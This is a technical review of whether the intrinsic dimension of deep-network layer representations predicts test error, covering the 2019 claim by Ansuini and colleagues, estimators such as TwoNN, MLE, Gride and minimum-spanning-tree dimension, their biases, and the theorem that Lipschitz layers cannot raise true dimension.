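# Intrinsic dimension of deep-network representations as a predictor of generalisation: the evidence and its disputes

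## Intrinsic dimension and the claim that it predicts test error

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the points locally, even when they lie on a curved surface. In a neural network, each layer turns an input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. Since 2019, several research groups have estimated the ID of these points and reported that networks with a lower ID in the last hidden layer, just before the final linear output, make fewer errors on data outside their training set.

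If that holds, an engineer could compare networks without labelled test data. It would also help with the older problem of why networks with far more parameters than training examples work on new inputs at all. Classical learning theory, which *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reviews, bounds the error on new data by the training error plus a term that depends on the model's complexity. In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out that such bounds often become vacuous at modern scales, because the complexity term typically grows with the number of parameters. The ID of a layer is not directly tied to the parameter count in this way.

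### A layer as a cloud of points

A network that classifies photographs is made up of layers of units. Given a photograph, each unit produces one number, its activation, so a layer with 4,096 units produces 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two thousand photographs give a cloud of two thousand points. This cloud is the layer's representation, and the number of units, 4,096, is its ambient dimension.

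The network's designer fixes the ambient dimension of each layer, and it can vary greatly from layer to layer. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, takes in 150,528 pixel values, has 802,816 activations after its first block of layers, and has 4,096 units in its last hidden layer. The ID depends on what the trained network does with its inputs, so it can't be determined from the design.

A thin wire coiled into five full turns, with a radius of 1 and a height of 2.45, shows the difference between ambient dimension and ID. Each point on the wire has three coordinates, (cos *t*, sin *t*, 0.078*t*), so the ambient dimension is three. The single number *t* is enough to locate a point along the wire, so the ID is one.

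Linear dimension instead counts the straight directions needed to describe the points. It is usually measured with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix give the variance along each one. For this spring, the three directions account for about 39, 33 and 28 per cent of the variance. All three are needed, so the linear dimension is three.

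The same spring shows why an estimated ID can differ from the true one. Neighbouring turns are 0.49 apart. A neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around a point on the wire contains a short, nearly straight piece of wire, which one coordinate can describe. A neighbourhood of radius 1 contains pieces of several turns, which together look more like the surface of a cylinder, and a surface needs two coordinates. The size of the neighbourhood is called the scale of the estimate. A small sample has a similar effect. Fifty points spread evenly along the wire are about 0.6 apart, so each point's nearest neighbour is on another turn, and an estimate from these points would describe the cylinder.

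The same gap between curved and linear descriptions appears in deep networks, where it is much wider. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019), which started the present debate, estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18 for the last hidden layer of VGG-16, whereas covering 90 per cent of the variance took about 200 principal components.

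Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, had already estimated an ID of 19 for a 512-unit layer of ResNet-34, another image classifier. They tested this estimate by training a second network to compress the layer's 512 numbers into 19. Accuracy on a set of 100 image categories fell from 83.4 to 77.0 per cent, so the 19 coordinates kept most of the useful information.

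The manifold hypothesis underlies all this work. It assumes that data with many recorded coordinates, such as the pixels of photographs, lie on or near a manifold, a possibly curved surface that a few coordinates describe locally. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the name loosely covers a family of such assumptions. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls the hypothesis controversial for natural images but reports evidence for it.

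### Test error and the generalisation gap

Test error is a model's error on data not used to train it. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Papers use "generalisation" for both, and the two can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Suppose one classifier gets 20 per cent of its training images and 25 per cent of its test images wrong, while a second gets 2 per cent and 20 per cent wrong. The second is better because its test error is lower, but the gap between its training and test error is larger, at 18 points against 5. A network that guesses at random has a gap of about zero.

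The conflict disappears when every model in a comparison fits its training data perfectly, because training error is then zero and the gap equals the test error. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) compared image classifiers that all reached perfect training accuracy, so ranking them by error on held-out images also ranked them by gap. *IdEst* (2026), which uses ID to judge representations learned without labels, assumes a perfect fit and equates generalisation error with expected test loss. In practice the two quantities are nearly but not exactly equal, because large networks often stop a little short of a perfect fit, and because the loss, the continuous penalty that training minimises, rarely reaches zero even when every label is predicted correctly.

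The main studies of representations use intrinsic dimension to predict test error. Ansuini and colleagues used top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, and did not examine the generalisation gap. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "generalisation" to mean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories.

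The paper on embedding dimension and distributional convergence, from the same research group, bounds the generalisation gap in its theorem and measures that gap in its experiments on small image datasets. For large pretrained models it uses test accuracy instead, because the training data and training losses are not available. This substitution is harmless if the large models all fit their training data about equally well, but otherwise a bound on the gap cannot by itself explain a difference in test accuracy.

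### Reading the correlations

Nearly all the evidence consists of correlations across sets of models, and three coefficients recur. All run from −1 to 1, with zero for no association. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. Spearman's applies Pearson's formula to the models' ranks on each quantity instead of the values. Kendall's is the share of model pairs in which the model with the higher ID also has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A Kendall coefficient of 0.8 thus means that the model with the higher ID has the higher error in 90 per cent of pairs.

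The choice of correlation coefficient matters most when there are few models and one of them is unusual. Five imaginary networks might have IDs of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 25 and test errors of 8, 7, 6, 5 and 20 per cent. Among the first four, error falls as ID rises, but the fifth pulls Pearson's coefficient for the whole set up to 0.92. Spearman's is zero and Kendall's is −0.2. A high Pearson coefficient can come from a contrast between one old, weak network and all the rest, and it may not help anyone choose among the good ones. Rank coefficients guard against this but ignore the size of the differences.

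The sign of a reported correlation can also mislead readers. If lower ID goes with better performance, ID correlates positively with error and negatively with accuracy, and some authors flip the sign so that a positive number always means a successful prediction.

### Four quantities with the same name

The claim about test error concerns the intrinsic dimension (ID) of representations. Three other quantities in the same literature are also called "intrinsic dimension", and evidence about one of the four is not evidence about the others.

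The ID of the input data is measured on the images or other inputs before any network processes them. Pope and colleagues estimated it at between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, depending on the number of neighbours used in the calculation, compared with 150,528 pixel values per image. For MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, they found 7 to 13. They also found that networks need more training examples to reach a given test error when the data have a higher ID. Because this ID is the same for every network trained on ImageNet, it can help explain why one task is harder than another but can't be used to distinguish a good ImageNet classifier from a bad one.

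A second usage of the term refers to the number of free parameters a network needs to learn a task. To measure it, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted training to a random subspace of *d* dimensions and raised *d* until the network performed well enough. The network's *D* weights are θ = θ₀ + *P*θ_*d*, where θ₀ is the frozen starting point, *P* is a fixed random matrix and θ_*d* holds the *d* numbers that training can change. A network with 199,210 parameters needed only about 750 of these numbers to reach 90 per cent of its normal performance on MNIST. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models and found that adapting one of them to a paraphrase-detection task took about 200 parameters by the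 same 90 per cent standard.

The most recent use of this second meaning produced a correlation that is easy to confuse with the one at issue here. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Gemma-3 4B on the same school mathematics problems with 14 different styles of worked solution. For each style they found the smallest number of trainable parameters that brought training accuracy up to a common threshold. Answers without reasoning required more than five billion parameters, while solutions written as short programs, which a computer then ran, required about 1.5 million. Across the styles, the Spearman correlation between this count and test accuracy was 0.93, after a sign flip of the kind described above. The calculation does not use activations, and it compares ways of presenting a task to a single model,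 whereas the 2019 claim compares different models on a single task.

In the remaining usage, each point in the cloud is a complete setting of the network's weights. As the weights change during training, they trace a path through a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, proved, under stated conditions on the loss and the training process, that the largest generalisation gap anywhere on this path is bounded by a quantity that grows roughly with the square root of the path's dimension and shrinks with more training examples. The bound applies to the gap, not the test error. The supporting correlations are also disputed, since Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, trace many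 of them to the learning rate.

### The 2019 claim and what is in dispute

Ansuini and colleagues used training images to estimate the ID of the last hidden layer in 14 image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, and found that it correlated with top-5 test error (Pearson coefficient 0.94). They concluded that the ID of this layer can indicate how well a network generalises without a separate validation set. They did not find the same pattern for linear dimension, and suggested that the networks that generalise are those that map their data onto low-dimensional but not necessarily flat manifolds.

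The practical part of this claim requires only that the correlation be stable from one set of models to another. The suggested explanation of why networks generalise also requires that the estimates capture a real dimension and that this dimension contributes to generalisation. Later research has questioned both parts, and the disagreements concern three main questions.

- What do the estimates measure? Schulte (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argues from theory and experiment that the common estimators do not follow the true ID of a representation at all. Brown and colleagues had noticed a symptom. Each layer is a function of the one before, so in their view the true ID cannot rise from layer to layer, yet the estimates climb in the early layers. They blame the estimator and keep using it, on the grounds that consistent comparisons are all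 they need. That defence protects the predictor but leaves the explanation in terms of dimension without much support.

- Is the correlation confounded? Large networks tend to have both lower estimated ID and lower test error, so ID may predict error only because it is a roundabout measure of size. In the study of alignment, Yu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.756 between ID and the logarithm of the parameter count. They take this as a point in favour of ID, as a geometric account of why scale helps. A partial correlation, which is what remains between two quantities after the linear effect of a third is removed, can show whether ID carries information beyond size. Showing that ID is the reason size helps would take experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

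- Where does the relation fail? Brown and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, the family of training techniques that discourage overfitting, keeps lowering the ID of the last layer even after it has begun to hurt accuracy on held-out images. For language models, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports that better models tend to have lower ID in the last layer, but calls the measure only a weak proxy for generalisation.

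## How the dimension of a layer is estimated

Intrinsic dimension is a property of the distribution that the points come from, not of the finite sample. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a single curve can always be drawn through a finite set of points, which would make any data set one-dimensional. Estimating the dimension from a sample therefore requires assumptions about how the points scatter.

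Most of the estimators applied to neural networks use the fact that, in *d* dimensions, the volume within a distance *r* of a point grows as r^d. Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the expected number of neighbours by 4 on a surface and by 262,144 in 18 dimensions. A sample of two thousand images is too small to show growth on that scale directly, so the estimators infer it from small differences between the distances to the closest neighbours.

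### TwoNN: the first two neighbours

The 2019 claim is based on TwoNN, an estimator that Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, TwoNN uses only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest.

Suppose the points are scattered at random, with a density ρ that is constant around each point at least as far as its second neighbour. The ball around a point that reaches its nearest neighbour has volume v₁ = ω·r₁^d, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. The shell between the first and second neighbours has volume v₂ = ω(r₂^d − r₁^d). Facco and colleagues prove that v₁ and v₂ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, with rate ρ.

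The ratio of two such quantities exceeds a value *R* with probability 1/(1 + R), whatever the rate, so the unknown density drops out at this step. Writing μ for r₂/r₁, the ratio v₂/v₁ equals μ^d − 1. The probability that μ exceeds some value *x* is therefore x^(−d), and differentiating gives the density of μ:

f(μ) = d · μ^(−(d+1)), for μ ≥ 1

Ratios from crowded and sparse regions of the cloud can now go into one calculation. For *N* points, treating the ratios as independent, the log-likelihood is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. Its derivative with respect to *d* is N/d − Σ ln μᵢ, which is zero at

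d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

If five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08, the logarithms of those ratios are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077. These add up to 0.423, so the estimated dimension is 5/0.423, or about 11.8. The ratio of 1.20 makes up 43 per cent of the sum, and without it the estimate from the other four points is 16.6. A single point affects the estimate less in a larger sample. The standard error is roughly d/√N, or 0.4 for a dimension of 18 and 2,000 images, but this doesn't include the biases described below.

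Ratios for different dimensions get harder to tell apart as the dimension rises. The median ratio in d dimensions is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.039 for d = 18 and 1.035 for d = 20.

Facco and colleagues fit a line instead of maximising the likelihood. They take F(μ) to be the share of points whose ratio is no larger than μ. Since −ln(1 − F(μ)) = *d* ln μ, plotting the left side against ln μ should give a straight line through the origin, and its slope *d* is the estimated dimension. They leave the largest 10 per cent of ratios out of the fit because a few outliers can tilt the line. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the full fit gave 6.05 and the trimmed fit 22.16. On a uniform 14-dimensional cube, trimming changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91.

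For the five ratios above, excluding the largest, for which F is 1 and the logarithm is undefined, the line has a slope of 14.2. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) instead defines TwoNN as the average of −ln(1 − F)/ln μ over the points, which gives 12.6 on the same four ratios. The likelihood and line versions agree as the sample grows, but on small samples two papers' TwoNN estimates may differ only because they use different versions.

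### More neighbours: the MLE estimator and Gride

Two distances per point is very little information. The MLE estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, uses the distances to the *K* nearest neighbours. With T_j(x) for the distance from point *x* to its *j*-th neighbour, the estimate at *x* is

d_K(x) = [ (1/(K−1)) · Σ ln( T_K(x) / T_j(x) ) ]^(−1), summing over j = 1, …, K−1

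In high dimensions most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the *K*-th, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Dividing by K − 2 instead of K − 1 removes the bias in the limit of large samples, and the variance at each point is then d²/(K − 3). With K = 20, the standard deviation at a single point is about a quarter of the dimension, so a usable estimate for a layer has to combine many points.

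The method of combining the individual estimates makes a large difference. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary average. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2005 that, if the points are treated as independent, the maximum-likelihood estimate for the whole sample is the harmonic mean of the individual estimates, found by averaging their inverses and inverting the result. With K = 2, the five ratios used above give individual estimates of 20.5, 10.5, 50.5, 5.5 and 13.0. Their ordinary average is 20.0 and their harmonic mean is 11.8, exactly the TwoNN value. TwoNN in its likelihood form is the MLE estimator with K = 2 and MacKay and Ghahramani's average.

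Binnie and colleagues confirmed the advantage of the harmonic mean on 2,500 points from two six-dimensional shapes, a sphere and the set of 4 × 4 rotation matrices. With the ordinary average, the MLE estimates became very large at small *K*, but with the harmonic mean they were most accurate there. As *K* grew towards 50, the estimates settled too low for the sphere and too high for the rotation matrices. The same method and sample size can therefore give different estimates for two shapes with the same true dimension.

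Gride reaches further out in another way. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, kept a single ratio for each point but formed it from more distant neighbours, usually the 2*k*-th and the *k*-th. If the density is constant out to the 2*k*-th neighbour, the ratio μ has density

f(μ) = d · (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [ B(k, k) · μ^((2k−1)d + 1) ]

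where B(k, k), a value of the beta function, makes the total probability equal 1. Setting k = 1 recovers TwoNN. For larger *k* there is no closed formula for the best *d*, and a computer has to find the maximum numerically.

Raising *k* makes the estimate less sensitive to noise at very short distances. It also requires the density to be uniform over a larger region, as the documentation of the software package *intRinsic* (2021) notes. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes the same trade-off and proposes choosing the neighbourhood separately for each point.

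Researchers working on language and speech models often try many values of the scale *k* and pick one where the estimate is stable. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports trying values from 1 to 4,096. For the speech model WavLM-base-plus, the procedure selected *k* = 2 in the first five layers and *k* = 1, which is plain TwoNN, in the rest. Comparing that model's early and late layers therefore means comparing estimates made at different scales.

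### The length of the shortest tree

The minimum spanning tree (MST) of a set of points is the shortest set of straight edges that joins them all. If *n* points fill a *d*-dimensional region of fixed size, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/d). The tree has n − 1 edges, so its total length grows as n · n^(−1/d), or n^((d−1)/d). This is the square root of *n* for a surface (d = 2) and a constant for a curve (d = 1), because the length stops growing once the tree follows the curve from end to end.

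To turn this into an estimate, one draws random subsamples of increasing size, builds the tree for each, and fits a line to the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of *n*. The slope *m* should be (d − 1)/d, and therefore

d = 1/(1 − m)

*IdEst* applies this method to samples of 50,000 images. The same quantity is also called the zero-dimensional persistent homology dimension, which Birdal and colleagues measured on training paths.

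The formula is sensitive to small errors in the slope when the dimension is high, because the slope is then close to 1. A slope of 0.94 gives a dimension of about 17, and a slope of 0.95 gives 20. Doubling the number of points multiplies the length of the tree by 1.919 in the first case and by 1.932 in the second, so an error of less than one per cent in this factor shifts the estimate by about three dimensions.

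Binnie and colleagues show that an error of ε in the slope turns a dimension of *d* into d/(1 − εd). At a true dimension of 20, overestimating the slope by 0.05 makes the estimated dimension infinite, and a larger overestimate makes it negative. They observed this instability on a 70-dimensional cube with a related method, which uses the total length of the nearest-neighbour graph.

### Linear measures

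There are several ways to turn the covariance eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … into a single figure for linear dimension. One common summary is the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If *D* components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio equals *D*. The ratio is 2.9 for the coiled wire described earlier. The other common summary is the number of principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance, which is three for the wire.

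The two summaries can differ widely. If one component carries half the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4, because the squares in the denominator give most weight to the largest eigenvalue, but covering 90 per cent of the variance takes 81 components. Some papers use a third summary, effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. A reported "linear dimension" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

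The 90 per cent cut-off is also a convention. Ansuini and colleagues looked for a gap between the large and negligible eigenvalues but found a smooth decline. They called their own count of components an ad hoc estimate.

Principal component analysis can also estimate ID when applied to a small neighbourhood of each point, where a curved surface is nearly flat. The estimate then depends mainly on the rule for deciding which eigenvalues count as large. Binnie and colleagues ran eight such rules on 5,000 points from a flat 20-dimensional set, with 80 neighbours per point, and got estimates ranging from 1 to 20. The method also can't return a dimension larger than the number of neighbours.

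### Underestimation in high dimensions

Ansuini and colleagues report that TwoNN is very accurate for dimensions below about 20 and moderately underestimates higher ones, so they advise treating estimates above that as lower bounds. The threshold falls within the range that matters most here, since their estimates for the last hidden layers of 14 image classifiers ran from about 12 to about 25.

Schulte and David Rügamer, the co-author of the 2026 paper, drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeated this 20 times for each dimension, and ran both TwoNN and the MLE estimator with *K* = 20. Both estimates were too low, by a margin that grew drastically with the true dimension, and changing *K* did not fix this. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used small dimensions, where the bias looks harmless. At high dimensions, an estimate can be so far below the true dimension that,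 even as a lower bound, it gives little idea of its value.

Part of the cause is that a sample of ordinary size is very sparse in a high-dimensional space. If 5,000 points are spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball around the centre needs a radius of about 0.014 in two dimensions to contain one point on average, 0.65 in 20 dimensions and 0.84 in 50. In high dimensions, the neighbourhood that the theory treats as local therefore extends across much of the data set, and the assumption of constant density out to the second neighbour is unlikely to hold. Halving the spacing between points in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points.

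Edges add to the problem. In a 20-dimensional ball, only 12 per cent of the volume lies within nine-tenths of the radius, so most points are close to the boundary and lack neighbours on one side. Their distances to the remaining neighbours no longer follow the formula.

In their survey, Binnie and colleagues tested 13 estimators on standard shapes, using samples of 625 to 5,000 points. Most did well up to about six dimensions and struggled beyond that. Only DANCo and ESS were rated good for high dimensions, whereas most of the evidence on neural networks comes from TwoNN, MLE, Gride and the MST dimension.

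Estimators do not always underestimate dimension. On sets of rotation matrices they often overestimated it, and a correction learned from balls and spheres would make some estimates worse. Good benchmark scores can also mislead, because researchers often get them by tuning an estimator's settings until it returns an answer they already know. This tuning is impossible for a layer of a network, because its true dimension is unknown.

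The number of units in a layer has little effect on the estimate by itself. Schulte and Rügamer held the true dimension at 50, varied the ambient dimension, and found that the estimates hardly changed, though they remained too low. Ansuini and colleagues reached the same conclusion with artificial data embedded in 100,000 dimensions. Both results follow because the method uses only the distances between points, which stay the same when the points are placed in a larger space.

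### Scale, sample size and noise

Real data have different dimensions at different scales. Facco and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 points on a flat plane, to which they added slight noise in 20 perpendicular directions. The points look two-dimensional at distances much larger than the noise, but the estimate rises at distances comparable to it, because there the noise spreads the points in every direction.

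TwoNN has no setting for scale, but the sample size acts as one, because a smaller sample has larger gaps between neighbours. The usual check is to repeat the estimate on random subsets of the points. On the noisy plane, the estimate is close to 2 with around 1,000 points and rises with more, because neighbours become close enough for the estimate to pick up the noise. With only a handful of points it falls towards 1, since two points always lie on a line. Facco and colleagues take the plateau between these extremes as the relevant dimension. For 1,032 handwritten "2"s from MNIST, the estimate plateaus at 13.4 between 300 and 500 images, and using all the images gives an overestimate.

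Gride changes the scale by raising *k*, without discarding data. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports that, on a noisy two-dimensional dataset, Gride's estimates settled faster and were steadier than those of TwoNN with subsampling. Scale also matters for predicting performance, since among pretrained classifiers the estimates made at small scales predict accuracy best.

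Ansuini and colleagues applied the subsampling check to the last hidden layer of VGG-16, and the estimated ID was low and stable across sample sizes. As a control, they estimated the ID of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the layer. That estimate was two orders of magnitude higher and kept growing with sample size. This is good evidence that the layer has structure its covariance does not capture, and that TwoNN does not return a low estimate for every cloud of that size.

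A plateau is weaker evidence that the estimate itself is right. The spacing between points scales as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d the dimension, so a tenfold cut in the sample widens the gaps by just 14 per cent in 18 dimensions but more than triples them in two. Similarly, raising k from 1 to 64 in Gride widens the neighbourhood in 18 dimensions by only about a quarter. An estimate can therefore look stable over a wide range of sample sizes because the scale has barely changed.

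Noise is a particular worry for neural networks, where a layer has thousands of units and an estimated intrinsic dimension of a few dozen at most. Binnie and colleagues found that every estimator they tested was vulnerable to Gaussian noise in all the ambient coordinates, most clearly when the ambient dimension was much larger than the intrinsic one. For some estimators, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changed the results substantially. The team had tuned the settings on clean data, and they allow that methods such as Gride might perform better with a setting chosen to avoid the scale of the noise. Most of the estimators were robust to a small number of outliers.

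The literature disagrees about how noise affects the MST dimension. *IdEst* recommends this estimator partly for its robustness, citing theorems showing that closely related quantities change little when the data are perturbed slightly. In the survey's experiments, the same estimator tended to overestimate the dimension of noisy data. These findings can both hold, because a small change in tree length can produce a large change in *d* when the slope is near 1.

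### Uneven density and evenly spaced points

The density cancels out of the TwoNN formula only if it is roughly constant between a point and its second neighbour. Estimators that use 20 or 128 neighbours need it to be roughly constant over a wider region. Where the density changes quickly, the change alters the ratios of neighbour distances, and the estimator can't separate this effect from that of dimension. One of the survey's hardest test sets is a 10-dimensional manifold in 40 coordinates on which both the density and the curvature vary. Most estimators would need far more than 5,000 points to estimate its dimension accurately.

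Estimates can also fail when points are spaced too regularly. *IdEst* gives the example of up to 200 points spaced evenly along a helix, whose true dimension is 1. Except at the ends, each point has one neighbour in front and one behind at practically the same distance. The ratio μ is therefore close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so N divided by the sum of the logarithms goes to infinity as the points become denser. The MLE estimator is also wrong, but by much less. On a long straight row of evenly spaced points, its formula with K = 20 gives about 1.2. The MST dimension is correct, because the tree follows the helix and its length stops growing as points are added, which gives a slope of 0 and a dimension of 1.

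TwoNN fails here because its derivation requires independent random points, and evenly spaced points are not independent. Self-supervised training, which uses no labels, often rewards representations that spread out evenly, and *IdEst* argues that this makes the points dependent and TwoNN and MLE unreliable. The helix is an extreme case, however. A trained network processes each image separately, so a random sample of new images still gives independent points, however evenly the network spreads them overall. The argument is stronger for training images, which have influenced one another's positions through the weights, and Ansuini and colleagues used training images for their estimates.

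## Whether the estimates measure a true dimension

Ansuini and colleagues estimated ID layer by layer in 14 pretrained classifiers: AlexNet, eight networks of the VGG family and five ResNets. They gave each network 500 photographs from each of seven ImageNet categories (koalas, butterflies and five breeds of dog), ran TwoNN on each category separately and averaged the results. The estimate rose through the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet networks it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the network. These networks differ greatly in depth, but their curves nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth. AlexNet had a smaller rise, and a small network trained on MNIST had none.

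The fall in estimated dimension fits the claim about test error, because it ends in the low values of the last hidden layer. The rise is harder to explain, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer alone and so cannot add degrees of freedom. The peak estimates for a single category are also far above the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues estimated for the raw images of ImageNet as a whole.

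### What changes the profile

In a VGG-16 network with random weights, the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed almost level from input to output. Ansuini and colleagues explain that a random layer acts roughly like a rotation, which preserves the distances between points, so the low intrinsic dimension of the input carries through. Training raised the estimate in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. Layer width does not explain the rise, because in the trained network the estimate kept growing after the number of units per layer began to shrink.

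The number of principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance was one to two orders of magnitude larger than the TwoNN estimate. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, for example, it was about 200, while the TwoNN estimate was 18. The component count also changed across the layers in much the same way in the trained network as in the untrained one, whereas the TwoNN curves for the two networks were very different.

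To find out what causes the early rise, the group drew a random number between 0 and 100 for each MNIST image and added it to every pixel, which changed the image's brightness but not the digit's shape. The estimated ID of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98 per cent correctly, and its estimates now rose and then fell with depth, like those of the large networks. The group concluded that photographs vary strongly in features irrelevant to the label, such as brightness and contrast. This variation stretches the cloud of points along a few directions and lowers the estimate at the input, and the estimate rises as the early layers remove it.

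Adding an independent random number to each image in this experiment could not have reduced the number of coordinates needed to describe the images, and could have increased it by one at most. Yet the estimate fell by ten. Two altered images can be close neighbours only if their random numbers nearly match, so the neighbours of each image lie mostly along a single line.

### Why a layer cannot raise the true dimension

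Schulte and Rügamer turned the puzzle of the early rise into a theorem. They use two standard definitions of dimension. The pointwise dimension at a point *x* depends on μ(B(x, r)), the probability that a random data point falls within distance *r* of *x*:

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r → 0

On a surface this probability shrinks like r², so the ratio tends to 2. TwoNN, the MLE estimator and Gride are all designed to estimate this limit. The Hausdorff dimension instead describes a whole set, by how the number of small pieces needed to cover it grows as the pieces shrink.

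The theorem applies to Lipschitz maps, which are functions *f* that stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor *L*:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

Linear and convolutional layers are Lipschitz, and so are the usual activation functions, pooling, residual connections and normalisation at inference time. A chain of Lipschitz maps is Lipschitz too.

The proof for the pointwise dimension is short. Every data point within distance ρ of *x* lands within distance Lρ of f(x). Writing ν for the distribution of the points after the layer, this means

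ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ))

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative for small ρ, reverses the inequality:

log ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log L + log ρ)

As ρ shrinks to zero, log ρ goes to −∞ and the constant log L stops mattering. The right-hand side tends to d(x), so the dimension at f(x) is at most the dimension at x. A similar argument covers the Hausdorff dimension, since a Lipschitz map enlarges the pieces of a cover by at most a factor of L. The true ID therefore can't rise from one layer to the next.

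Few network operations fall outside the theorem. Standard self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text, is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, though not on all inputs at once. Operations that jump, such as rounding or keeping only the *k* largest values, are not Lipschitz. They usually cannot raise the dimension either, because a layer that switches between finitely many Lipschitz branches produces a finite union of pieces, and the Hausdorff dimension of such a union is the highest dimension among its pieces.

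Schulte and Rügamer use the same rule for unions to answer another objection, that images of different classes may lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. The theorem then applies to each manifold. They also estimated ID separately for each class in ResNet-34 and other classifiers, and the estimates still rose in the early layers.

They conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true ID, even in a relative sense. An estimator that was always too low could still rank the layers correctly by ID, but these estimates sometimes rise where the true ID stays level or falls, so they don't reliably give the right order either. They propose, as a minimum requirement for future estimators, that the estimates should not increase from layer to layer, though an estimator could meet this requirement and still be wrong.

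### The thin rectangle

A layer can raise the estimated dimension without raising the true dimension by stretching the data in a direction where it was too thin for the sample to resolve. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes this effect for a manifold that appears one-dimensional because one large factor has elongated it.

Suppose 1,000 points lie at random in a rectangle 1 unit long and 0.00001 wide. The points are about 0.001 apart along the length, a hundred times the width, so the distances between neighbours depend almost entirely on position along the length, and TwoNN returns about one. If a layer then multiplies the short side by 100,000, the points fill a unit square and TwoNN returns about two. The true ID is two both before and after, and the layer is a linear map that satisfies the theorem with L = 100,000.

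The proof discards log L because log ρ dwarfs it once ρ is small enough. The points here are too far apart for that. In base 10, log L is 5 and log ρ at their typical spacing is −3, so the discarded term is the larger of the two in magnitude. With a million points in the rectangle, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour would be about a sixth of the width, and the estimate would be close to two. For a curved set with dozens of dimensions, no realistic sample would be large enough to bring the estimate that close to the true dimension.

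Stretching can therefore explain the rise without contradiction. The same explanation applies to the luminance experiment, where brightness is the long side of the rectangle and the digit's shape is the short sides. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* trains a convolutional network on artificial data built from a hierarchy of features, with no irrelevant directions to remove, and finds that the estimated dimension falls steadily with depth, with no rise. It uses a different estimator, based on how the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the sample grows.

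Noise, by contrast, pushes the estimates up, as it did on Facco and colleagues' noisy plane. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of known dimension, with noise of scale 0.05 in a 32-dimensional space. For true dimensions of 1 to 8, the estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, and a one-dimensional set was estimated at 18.7. The error exceeded a reliability threshold fixed in advance, so the paper draws no conclusions from its ID measurements on networks.

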